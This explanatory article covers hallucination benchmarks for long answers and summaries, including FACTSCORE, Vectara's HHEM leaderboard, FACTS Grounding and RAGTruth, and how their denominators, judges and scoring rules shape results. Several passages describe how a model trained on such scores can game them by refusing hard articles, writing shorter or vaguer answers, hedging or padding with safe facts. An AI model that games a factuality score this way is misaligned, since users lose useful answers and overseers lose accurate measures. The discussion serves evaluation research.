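# Hallucination benchmarks for long answers and summaries, and what training for factuality does to their scores

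## What counts as a hallucination in a long answer, and what is a benchmark for it made of?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It sometimes produces statements that are wrong, or that nothing supports, in the same fluent prose as the rest of its output. Researchers call this hallucination, though some of them object that the word suggests a mind with disordered perceptions. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer because of one such error. The airline's support chatbot had described a bereavement-fare rule that did not exist.

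Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a model makes such errors. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure, so people can compare different models or versions of the same model. Benchmarking is fairly straightforward for questions with one-word answers. But people also ask chatbots for summaries, reports and explanations that run to several paragraphs, where it is harder to define an error and to calculate a score.

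### Faithfulness and factuality

The word hallucination covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality, as Bao, Li and colleagues point out in *FaithBench* (2025). A text is faithful if it agrees with the document that the user supplied, whether or not that document is true. It is factual if it agrees with the world, which a benchmark has to check against outside evidence such as web pages or an encyclopaedia.

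A summary can be factual without being faithful, or the reverse. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's own one-sentence summary and a summary from an early GPT model both correctly give it as 2016. On this point, both summaries are factual but unfaithful. For the opposite case, Bao and colleagues imagine a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this is faithful but false. If the summary instead says "water is odorless", it is true but counts as a hallucination by the standard of faithfulness.

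Which standard matters depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says, including its mistakes. When someone asks for a biography without supplying a document, only factuality can be checked. People disagree about summaries that add true information missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues defend these additions, arguing that a good human summary also draws on background knowledge. Vectara, a company that runs a well-known leaderboard for summaries, rules them out by instructing each model to use only the passage and not its internal knowledge.

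Whether a benchmark counts harmless additions as hallucinations can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues had people label 750 summaries from ten models, with a separate label, "benign", for additions that the passage did not support but that were true or sensible. Excluding benign additions, 61% of the summaries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a real or questionable hallucination, which put the model fourth. Including them raised the figure to 83% and moved the model to seventh. All the rates are high because the team picked passages whose summaries had divided the automatic detectors. In a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, so it isn't safe to assume that additions are usually harmless. That figure may well be lower now, since the summarisers of that time were far weaker than current models.

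Maynez and colleagues and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) use "factual hallucination" to mean a true statement that the source lacks, but *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses it to mean a factual error. The word "fabrication" avoids this ambiguity. A fabrication is a specific statement that the model presents as fact and that neither its source nor outside evidence supports. In the GPT summary, the candidate's name, "Zac Goldwin", was a fabrication, but the year 2016 was not.

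### From a long answer to a list of claims

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, consists of short technical questions. One asks for the heating value of a certain kind of coke in million Btu per short ton, and the grader only has to compare the response with the reference answer, 24.8. But a long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 35 separate pieces of information in the average ChatGPT biography, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on the whole text would lose most of this detail. Errors also became more frequent towards the end of an answer, which a test with short answers would miss.

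The other difficulty is that no complete answer key exists, because nobody can list everything a good biography might correctly contain. A grader can therefore check what is in the answer, but can't easily tell what else it should have included.

The usual remedy is to break the answer into claims. A claim is one short statement that someone can check separately; Min and colleagues call it an atomic fact. A judge, which in most benchmarks is an automatic system, then marks each claim as supported or unsupported by the evidence. Take an invented biography of an invented person:

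"Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist. Born in Bergen in 1902, she studied in Oslo and published a flora of Svalbard in 1938. She won the Linnean Medal."

Suppose the evidence is an encyclopaedia entry, also invented, that agrees with most of this but gives her birth year as 1904 and doesn't mention a medal.

| Claim | Encyclopaedia entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen was Norwegian | agrees | supported |
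| She was a botanist | agrees | supported |
| She was born in Bergen | agrees | supported |
| She was born in 1902 | gives 1904 | unsupported |
| She studied in Oslo | agrees | supported |
| She published a flora of Svalbard | agrees | supported |
| The flora came out in 1938 | agrees | supported |
| She won the Linnean Medal | silent | unsupported |

Here the answer has 6 supported claims (S) and 2 unsupported claims (U). Its factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported, S/(S+U), which is 6/8 or 75%. Its detail level is S, the number of supported claims.

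An unsupported claim may still be true, so U counts possible fabrications. The entry contradicts the birth year but doesn't mention the medal, which a real botanist might still have won. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported, all from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Specific sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were unsupported when the whole page was considered, often because it lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. The remaining ten were subjective or irrelevant statements, a case where Wikipedia contradicted itself, and annotation errors.

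Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. If the model had written only "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist", S would be 2, U would be 0 and factual precision would be 100%.

### The four parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark of this kind has prompts, evidence, a judge, and a rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a score. Vectara's leaderboard is a simple example. Its prompts are some 7,700 articles, each with an instruction to summarise it, and the evidence is the article itself. The judge is HHEM, Vectara's own hallucination detection model, which gives each summary a number between 0 and 1. The score is the percentage of summaries rated below 0.5, which count as hallucinations.

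Changing any one part of a benchmark changes what its score means. Min and colleagues use Wikipedia as evidence, so a true claim that Wikipedia lacks can lower a model's score. The judge can be a general-purpose language model with written instructions instead of a specialised detector. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses two such judges from different companies for answers based on a document, because models tend to give their own outputs higher scores.

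A benchmark also needs a scoring rule. In the same document-based test, a response fails if even one of its claims lacks support in the document. The Ellingsen biography, which scores 75% under the method of Min and colleagues, would have failed if the encyclopaedia entry had been the supplied document. The rule must also cover refusals. Vectara excludes them from the calculation and separately reports the share of articles that the model summarised. Cheng and colleagues also check whether the response addresses the user's request at all, since a short, evasive reply could otherwise score well.

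### One name, several denominators

Many benchmarks report a hallucination rate, but they don't all measure the same quantity because they currently use at least three different denominators.

Vectara calculates its hallucination rate per summary, so Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 13.6% means that HHEM rejected roughly one summary in seven, regardless of how many errors each one contained.

A second way to calculate a hallucination rate is to divide by the number of claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real user requests, shows that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for the older o3. It also shows the percentage of responses with at least one major incorrect claim, which was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. The rate for o3 is nearly three times as high by the first measure and more than four times as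 high by the second. The newer model gave slightly less detail, with 7.2 correct claims per response (the detail level S) compared with 7.7 for o3.

Jackson and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partly correctly or refused to answer. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives the same definition for version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in October 2026.

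OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* treats the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, while one of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) is a share of all responses except abstentions. Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a detail, because of uncertainty. Readers can calculate the difference this makes from the OpenAI page's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%.

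| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions that the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

A hallucination rate means little without its denominator. Every row uses the same answers, but the older model's rate is about three times the newer model's on the first and third denominators, and less than 1.5 times on the second. The gap is smaller there because the second denominator gives the newer model no credit for the questions on which it abstained.

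### How training changes a model

Developers now also train models against scores of this kind. A model trained this way is usually called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the choice is the next piece of text. When asked for Ellingsen's biography, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one of them, so the answer can differ each time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make some answers more probable and others less.

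In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they would like to see, and adjust the model's weights until it gives those answers a higher probability, word by word. The model can also learn the faults in the examples. For example, the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues worked with often contain true details that are not in the article, so training a model to reproduce them does not necessarily reward it for staying within the article.

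In preference tuning, developers take two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original. When the aim is factuality, software can do the marking. It samples two biographies from the model, counts S and U in each, and prefers the one with the higher precision. The training data includes both texts and which one was preferred, but not why. If the preferred biographies also tend to be shorter, the model is likely to start writing shorter answers too.

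In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers during training and a scoring program gives each one a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less so, and the cycle repeats with new answers. This tends to strengthen whatever raises the reward, including behavior the developers didn't intend. If the reward is factual precision, the one-line biography of Ellingsen scores higher than the full one. The full biography scores higher when the reward is S alone, despite its two unsupported claims, and a longer one with more supported claims would score higher still.

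A factuality-tuned policy is a model that has been trained further, by any of these methods, with a signal that favours factual or faithful answers. If such a policy scores better than the model it came from, its response style may have changed, meaning those properties of an answer that can change while the model's knowledge stays the same. The new biography of Ellingsen may be shorter and end before it mentions the medal. It may be less specific and put her birth "in the early twentieth century". If the model has a source, it may copy whole sentences from it. It may hedge ("she reportedly won a medal"), pad the text with safe facts, such as that Bergen is a city in Norway, or refuse to write the biography. Some of these changes remove false statements, though the answer generally loses detail too. Others leave every false statement in place and add true ones around it. Does a better score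 mean fewer fabricated statements, or only answers that are shorter, vaguer, more copied, more hedged or padded with safe facts?

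## How is the faithfulness of summaries scored?

The judge only has to check whether the source document supports the summary, so it doesn't need to search for evidence. Years before ChatGPT, researchers had classifiers for a similar task, natural language inference. Such a classifier takes two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, researchers use the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

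Suppose the source is the invented encyclopaedia entry on Marta Ellingsen. It entails that she was a botanist, contradicts the claim that she was born in 1902, and doesn't establish whether she won a medal. A faithfulness check accepts only claims that the source entails, so the claims about her birth year and the medal both fail.

### From entailment to a hallucination detector

The early classifiers did poorly on summaries because they were trained on pairs of single sentences, and a news article is much longer. *SummaC* (Laban and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by splitting both texts into sentences and scoring every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. In the simpler version, each summary sentence gets its highest score against any source sentence, and the summary's score is the average of these scores.

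If three summary sentences have best scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the summary gets their average, 0.65. One bad sentence lowers the average less in a longer summary, so errors are easier to miss. A summary with nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.10 gets about 0.87. The method can also give a low score to a correct sentence that combines facts from two parts of an article, because no single source sentence entails all of it.

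*TRUE* (Honovich and colleagues, 2022) compared checking methods on 11 existing datasets in which people had marked whether texts agreed with their sources. The best included large entailment models and methods that generate questions from the text and test whether the source gives the same answers.

Vectara cites both papers as prior research for its hallucination leaderboard. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, reproduces the leaderboard's documentation and results as of August 12, 2025. According to that documentation, Vectara trained its classifier, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), on open datasets from research into the factual consistency of summaries. HHEM takes a source and a summary together and gives a single score for the whole summary. Vectara prefers this to using a general-purpose language model as the judge,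 partly because a language model may share the mistakes of a similar model whose output it judges. Vectara has since used a language model as the judge too, in *FaithJudge*. It introduced that method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer from them. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* argues that a model's accuracy in summarising is a way to estimate how well such a system will do when the search results are accurate. The leaderboard's documentation also calls summarising a good analogue for how truthful models are overall.

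The results cast doubt on that second claim. In August 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, had a hallucination rate of 1.9%, lower than the 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1. Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, also did better, at 3.7%. It is much more plausible that these small or old models can stick to a short news article than that they know more about the world.

### How the leaderboard turns summaries into a rate

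Vectara gives every model the same instruction followed by an article. It originally asked for a concise summary covering the "core pieces of information" and told the model to use only the passage. It now forbids both outside knowledge and inference, asks the model to keep the passage's tone, limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length, and supplies a fixed sentence for the model to return if it can't summarise the text.

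HHEM then scores the summary from 0, for complete hallucination, to 1, for perfect factual consistency, and the leaderboard counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination (eDiscovery Today, *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation*, 2024). If a model writes four summaries that score 0.97, 0.81, 0.49 and 0.03, the last two count as hallucinations, so the hallucination rate is 50%. The summary at 0.49 counts just as much as the one at 0.03, and the one at 0.81 counts as fully consistent. A different cut-off could produce a different rate for the same summaries.

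The answer rate (the share of articles summarised) and the average summary length in words appear beside the hallucination rate. Both help explain a low hallucination rate, since a model can avoid errors by refusing difficult articles or writing very little.

Vectara has always left refusals out of the hallucination rate, but its method has changed. From the original set of 1,000 documents, it dropped the 169 that at least one model refused because certain words set off content filters. It calculated every model's rate on the remaining 831, so a model couldn't improve its position by refusing hard documents. On the current set, Vectara calculates each model's rate only on the articles that model summarised, and acknowledges that a model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles.

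To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose half the articles are easy and half are hard, and HHEM flags 5% of a model's summaries of the easy ones and 25% of its summaries of the hard ones. The model's hallucination rate is then 15%. If it starts refusing to summarize half of the hard articles, chosen at random, the rate falls to about 11.7%, although none of its summaries has improved. The only sign of the change is that its answer rate drops to 75%.

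Most models on the original leaderboard answered nearly every time. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct came sixth with a hallucination rate of 1.1%, but it answered only 89.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview had a hallucination rate of 1.3% and an answer rate of 91.2%. The hallucination rates cover only the 831 documents that every model summarized, so refusals can't have lowered them directly. But someone using Kimi-K2 on similar articles would have gone without a summary about one time in ten. Vectara's charts for the new set include only models that answered at least 95% of the time, which neither of these two did on the old set.

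### A new judge can change the rates by itself

Vectara has also replaced HHEM several times. The first version could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and version 2.0, announced in April 2024, removed that limit. Some models' summaries apparently stayed the same, so the records show the effect of a new judge. In Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* as of November 1, 2023, GPT-4's summaries averaged 81.1 words and those of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, averaged 119.9. The August 2025 table, which uses HHEM-2.1, gives exactly the same lengths and answer rates for both models, so Vectara most likely rescored the stored summaries.

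With the newer judge, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%, while Llama 2 7B's rose from 5.6% to 11.3%. Llama 2 7B's rate therefore went from about twice GPT-4's to about six times. The newer judge may well be more accurate, but the drop in GPT-4's rate between 2023 and 2025 probably reflects the change of judge rather than an improvement in the model.

### Why Vectara replaced the articles

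By 2025, the top twenty models on the leaderboard all had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.8%, which is about 5 to 15 flagged summaries on 831 documents. For a model with a true rate of 1%, chance could easily move the result by half a percentage point in either direction. Many of the differences in rank therefore meant very little.

The original documents were also short and came mainly from a public collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Vectara published the summaries with their sources, so outsiders could inspect them, but developers could also train on them.

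In late 2025 Vectara moved to a private set of more than 7,700 articles from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project as of May 2026 by the software agency DEV.co. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. It gives a personal account of panic attacks as an example of a low-complexity text, and a passage from a chip manual on how the voltages of 16 pins determine what a device does at startup as an example of a high-complexity one.

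The larger set reduces the effect of chance. At a hallucination rate of 3.3%, the margin of error is now about ±0.4 percentage points, if the articles are a fair sample of the texts the user cares about. Models' scores also differ more on the harder articles. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles.

The table below compares five models. Finix-S1-32B comes from the Chinese company Ant Group, which trained it with faithfulness in mind. Its rate on the new set is from March 2026, and the other models' rates on that set are from its launch.

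| Model | Old set: hallucination rate per summary | Old set: answer rate | Old set: average words | New set: hallucination rate per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning on the old set) | 1.4% | 99.3% | 96.4 | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | 100.0% | 82.3 | over 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 99.7% | 78.4 | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 99.8% | 100.6 | over 10% |

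The rankings changed a great deal on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, ranked 44th on the old set and first on the new one at launch. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranked 13th on the old set but far behind Flash-Lite on the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked outside the top 25.

Most of the models that did badly are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. However, the old results give little support for the idea that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. On the old set, GPT-5 had a rate of 4.9% with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with high reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.4% without its thinking mode and 4.5% with it. Reasoning may do more harm on long or technical texts, where there is more to infer. Testing this would require running the same model on the new articles with reasoning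 on and off.

The rise in the rates can't be attributed entirely to harder articles. Vectara also changed the prompt and the treatment of refusals, and DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 as the judge, where the old table used HHEM-2.1. A model that adds a sensible inference might have passed under the old prompt but broken the rules of the new one. Comparing the two columns of rates therefore can't show how much worse a model gets with longer articles. Comparing models within a single column is safer because they were all tested under the same conditions.

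Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. It sells HHEM, and the post introducing the new set ends by offering HHEM and a "Hallucination Corrector" to potential customers. One of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth on the old leaderboard with a rate of 0.9%. This isn't evidence that the figures are wrong, but outsiders can no longer check them properly because the articles are private and the judge is a commercial product. There is an open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, but DEV.co warns that its results may differ. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on the test itself, but they can still use other articles to train a model to score well on HHEM.

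### Do low rates go with short summaries?

Longer summaries can be expected to fail more often, because one bad statement can be enough for a judge to reject a summary and a longer summary contains more statements. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability that a summary of n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.5%, that is 3.0% for six claims and 5.8% for twelve. Halving the length would therefore roughly halve the hallucination rate per summary, even if the share of unsupported claims stayed the same. HHEM doesn't count claims, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

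The August 2025 table covers 161 models. In the quarter of models with the lowest hallucination rates, summaries averaged 77 words. The average was 81 words in each of the next two quarters and 89 in the quarter with the highest rates. Models that hallucinated more therefore tended to write longer summaries, as expected, but the tendency is small. Across all the models, the correlation between hallucination rate and summary length is about 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

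That figure depends heavily on the ten models with the highest rates, which are mostly small or old and whose summaries average only 71 words. Flan-T5-large, a Google model from 2022, averaged 20.9 words per summary but had a rate of 18.3%. Without these ten, the correlation rises to about 0.42. Also leaving out QwQ-32B-Preview, whose summaries averaged 201.5 words, lowers it to about 0.35. Among reasonably capable models, then, shorter summaries are moderately associated with lower rates, though dropping models after seeing the results can easily produce a spurious pattern.

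A model can evidently reach a low rate without writing unusually short summaries, and short summaries don't guarantee a low rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote summaries of nearly identical length, 61.6 and 61.5 words, but their rates were 9.1% and 0.8%. GPT-5's summaries were longer at high reasoning than at minimal reasoning, 96.4 words against 83.6, yet HHEM flagged far fewer of them. Finix had the lowest rate in the table with summaries slightly longer than average. On the new set, its summaries average 172.4 words, about twice as long as before, and its rate is still only 1.8%.

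A correlation between models can't show what would happen if one model started writing less. Models from the same company tend to be similar in both length and accuracy. The Claude models from 3.5 onwards wrote about 93 to 116 words and had hallucination rates between 4.2% and 4.9%, while the Gemini 2.0 models mostly wrote 60 to 65 words and had rates of about 1%. The gap could be due to length or to other differences in how Anthropic and Google train their models. The link between longer articles and higher rates on the new set also has more than one possible cause. Longer articles are harder to summarise, but the 20% limit also allows longer summaries of them, which leave more room for errors.

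Word count is also a crude measure of detail. Two 80-word summaries can contain quite different numbers of claims, and one may copy sentences from the article while the other rephrases them. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to ask the same model to summarize the same articles at different lengths, then count the supported and unsupported claims in each summary. If the shorter summaries had a lower hallucination rate per summary but the same share of unsupported claims, they would be briefer but no more faithful.

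## How are answers drawn from a supplied document scored?

People who give a chatbot a document often want something other than a summary, such as what a court decided, why a company's revenue fell or how two treatments compare. The response should still be faithful to the document, but it also has to answer the question. A judge that compares the response only with the document can't assess whether it answers the question.

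The FACTS Grounding benchmark, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched that December, tests for both. "Grounding" is another common term for faithfulness to a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the benchmark works.

### The prompts

Human contractors wrote the benchmark's 1,719 prompts, of which Google published 860 and kept 859 private. Each prompt combines a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000, or roughly 24,000 English words. They cover fields such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. In one prompt, the user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for people who wash windows for a living. In another, the document is about federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user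 asks what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded.

Some instructions also set a format. One requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, and the user asks which famous economists the document mentions. If the document contains only one fact about an economist, a model that follows the format may have to make up the other two.

The contractors avoided requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This makes the responses easier to check, since nearly everything in a good response should appear in the document. It also makes a high score weak evidence of how well a model would do harder work, such as finding an inconsistency in a set of accounts.

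The documents come from the public web, so models may well have seen many of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues don't think this spoils the test, because the requests are new and the model is supposed to use only the supplied text.

### One response through two stages

In version 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge every response sentence by sentence. The instructions for Gemini and GPT-4o list four labels: supported, unsupported, contradictory, and no support needed, which covers sentences such as greetings and opinions. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim.

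One of the requests that Jacovi and colleagues describe comes with a company's annual financial report. The user wants to know the main reasons why revenue fell in the third quarter. Suppose a model responds:

"Shipments were late because of a fire at the company's main factory. A competitor also cut its prices. The strong dollar reduced the value of sales abroad. Let me know if you would like more detail."

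Suppose also that the report mentions the fire and the competitor but not the dollar. The sentences about the fire and the competitor are supported, and the offer of more detail needs no support. The sentence about the dollar is unsupported, so the response fails, just as it would have if the model had invented all three reasons.

Without the sentence about the dollar, the response would pass. But a model can also pass this stage by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give this example for the same request: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports it, so the judges should accept it, though the user still doesn't know why revenue fell.

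A second stage, the eligibility check, is meant to catch such responses. The same three models compare the response with a baseline response and decide whether it has no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the user's request. They are shown the request but not the document, because their judgments matched human labels better without it. They can recognise a vague response but can't check what the document contains. A response is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. It then counts as inaccurate, even if it is perfectly faithful to the document.

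Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of responses that pass, and the final score is the average across the judges. The judges differ widely in strictness. Before the eligibility check, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of the responses that o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave to the public prompts, while GPT-4o passed only 50.1%. The judges also favoured their own responses, by 3.23% on average.

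### What the eligibility check changes

Jacovi and colleagues published the scores with and without the eligibility check, and reported that the check lowers them by 1% to 5%. The table shows the averages over all the prompts for five of the nine models.

| Model | Grounding only | After the eligibility check | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
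| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | 0.4 |

On these averages, no model lost more than 2.9 points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 4.5 on the private prompts alone. The check moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. This change in order means little, because the two models were less than a point apart both times and the margin of error on each score is nearly two points.

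The reduction is the share of responses that were faithful but evasive, since responses that failed on grounding were already counted as failures. For Gemini 1.5 Flash this is about 50 of the 1,719 responses, and for GPT-4o about 17. Either models seldom evade a request this badly, or the check misses many of the responses that do.

The rule is lenient, since a response can pass with one judge's approval even if the other two rate it evasive. Jacovi and colleagues chose it to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on grounding. The check is also pass/fail, so a response that gives only one of the company's reasons may well pass. It then scores the same as a response that gives all of them and has had more chances to go wrong. FACTS Grounding therefore penalises empty answers but doesn't measure how detailed the others are.

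### Version 2 and its lower scores

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* introduced version 2 in December 2025, alongside separate tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, runs the tests and holds the private prompts.

The prompts are the same as in version 1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three old judges, and their instructions changed too. The same two models also decide whether a response is eligible. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models, including these eight:

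| Model | Version 2 grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

The top score was 83.6 at the launch of version 1, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, and 74.2 at the launch of version 2. The two launches covered different models and used different judges, so the lower score doesn't mean that models became less faithful.

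A better comparison would use the same model under both versions. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores reported by developers, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently under version 1. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash score about 14 and 15 points lower. The developer may have tested slightly different models or used different settings, but gaps this large suggest that version 2 is much stricter.

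The new instructions probably explain much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues tried the old and new instructions on 320 responses that people had already rated. Their results imply that GPT-5 accepted 283 responses with the old instructions and 205 with the new ones, while the human raters accepted 252. As on Vectara's leaderboard, a change in judging alone can change scores.

Within version 2, newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 nearly 20 points below GPT-5. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score, a gap about the size of the margin of error, and 26 points above GPT-5.1's.

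GPT-5.1's lower score may mean that it made more unsupported claims than GPT-5, or that it evaded more requests. It is hard to tell which, because the version 2 results give only final scores, while for version 1 Google also published the scores before the eligibility check.

Even when unsupported claims are the only reason for a low score, the score doesn't show how many there were. If each claim in a 20-claim response had a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the response would pass only 36% of the time. A score like o3's could therefore come from responses in which 95% of the claims are supported or from responses that are mostly invented.

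### Marking the errors themselves

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators to mark the errors in nearly 18,000 responses from six models. The models worked from supplied text on 2,965 tasks of three kinds: answering everyday questions using three retrieved passages each, describing restaurants and nightlife venues using data from the review site Yelp, and summarizing news.

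Two annotators independently highlighted every span, or stretch of text, that the source contradicted or didn't support. If their annotations differed considerably, a third review followed. Annotators found it harder to locate hallucinations than to detect them. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained one, but 78.8% of the time on the spans.

The annotators sorted the spans into conflicts, which contradict the source, and baseless information, which the source lacks, and labeled each span evident or subtle. In a response about preparing for an ultrasound, for example, one model wrote that the best 3D pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy. The retrieved passage gives that range for good pictures but 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones, so the annotators marked an evident conflict. The model's advice to wait until 17 weeks to learn the baby's sex agrees with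 the passage. The all-or-nothing rule in FACTS Grounding would fail this response, as it would an entirely invented one.

An extra tag marks baseless information that may still be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues count such statements as hallucinations, but anyone who disagrees can leave them out and recalculate the results, which wouldn't be possible with a single verdict on each response.

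Counting spans can also change which model looks better. Each model in this table wrote 2,965 responses:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination | Marked spans | Spans per affected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 401 | 533 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 485 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,677 | 3,799 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,953 | 3,562 | 1.8 |

Llama 2 13B produced 276 fewer faulty responses than Mistral 7B, but annotators marked 237 more spans in the Llama model's responses because its errors are concentrated in fewer responses. Its 983 faulty venue descriptions contain 2,803 marked spans, nearly three each. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced almost the same number of faulty responses, but GPT-4's responses contain 9% fewer marked spans. Counting faulty responses is better for someone who has to throw away any response with an error, while counting spans is better for an editor who will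 correct each error.

Span counts favor short answers, which have fewer places to go wrong, so Niu and colleagues also report spans per 100 words. On the everyday questions, Mistral 7B had fewer spans than Llama 2 13B (594 against 654) but more per 100 words (0.59 against 0.48) because its answers were shorter. However, a model can lower this rate by padding its answers with safe text.

The spans also show what kinds of errors models make and where. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to the everyday questions. In those answers and in the summaries, errors tended to come towards the end, as Min and colleagues found with biographies. In the venue descriptions, more errors came in the first half, where models often got the attributes of the business wrong. Some models treated an empty field in the data as a "no", so a blank entry for Wi-Fi could become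 a statement that the bar has none. A developer could fix that fairly easily, but wouldn't learn of it just from knowing that 68.6% of the descriptions contained a hallucination.

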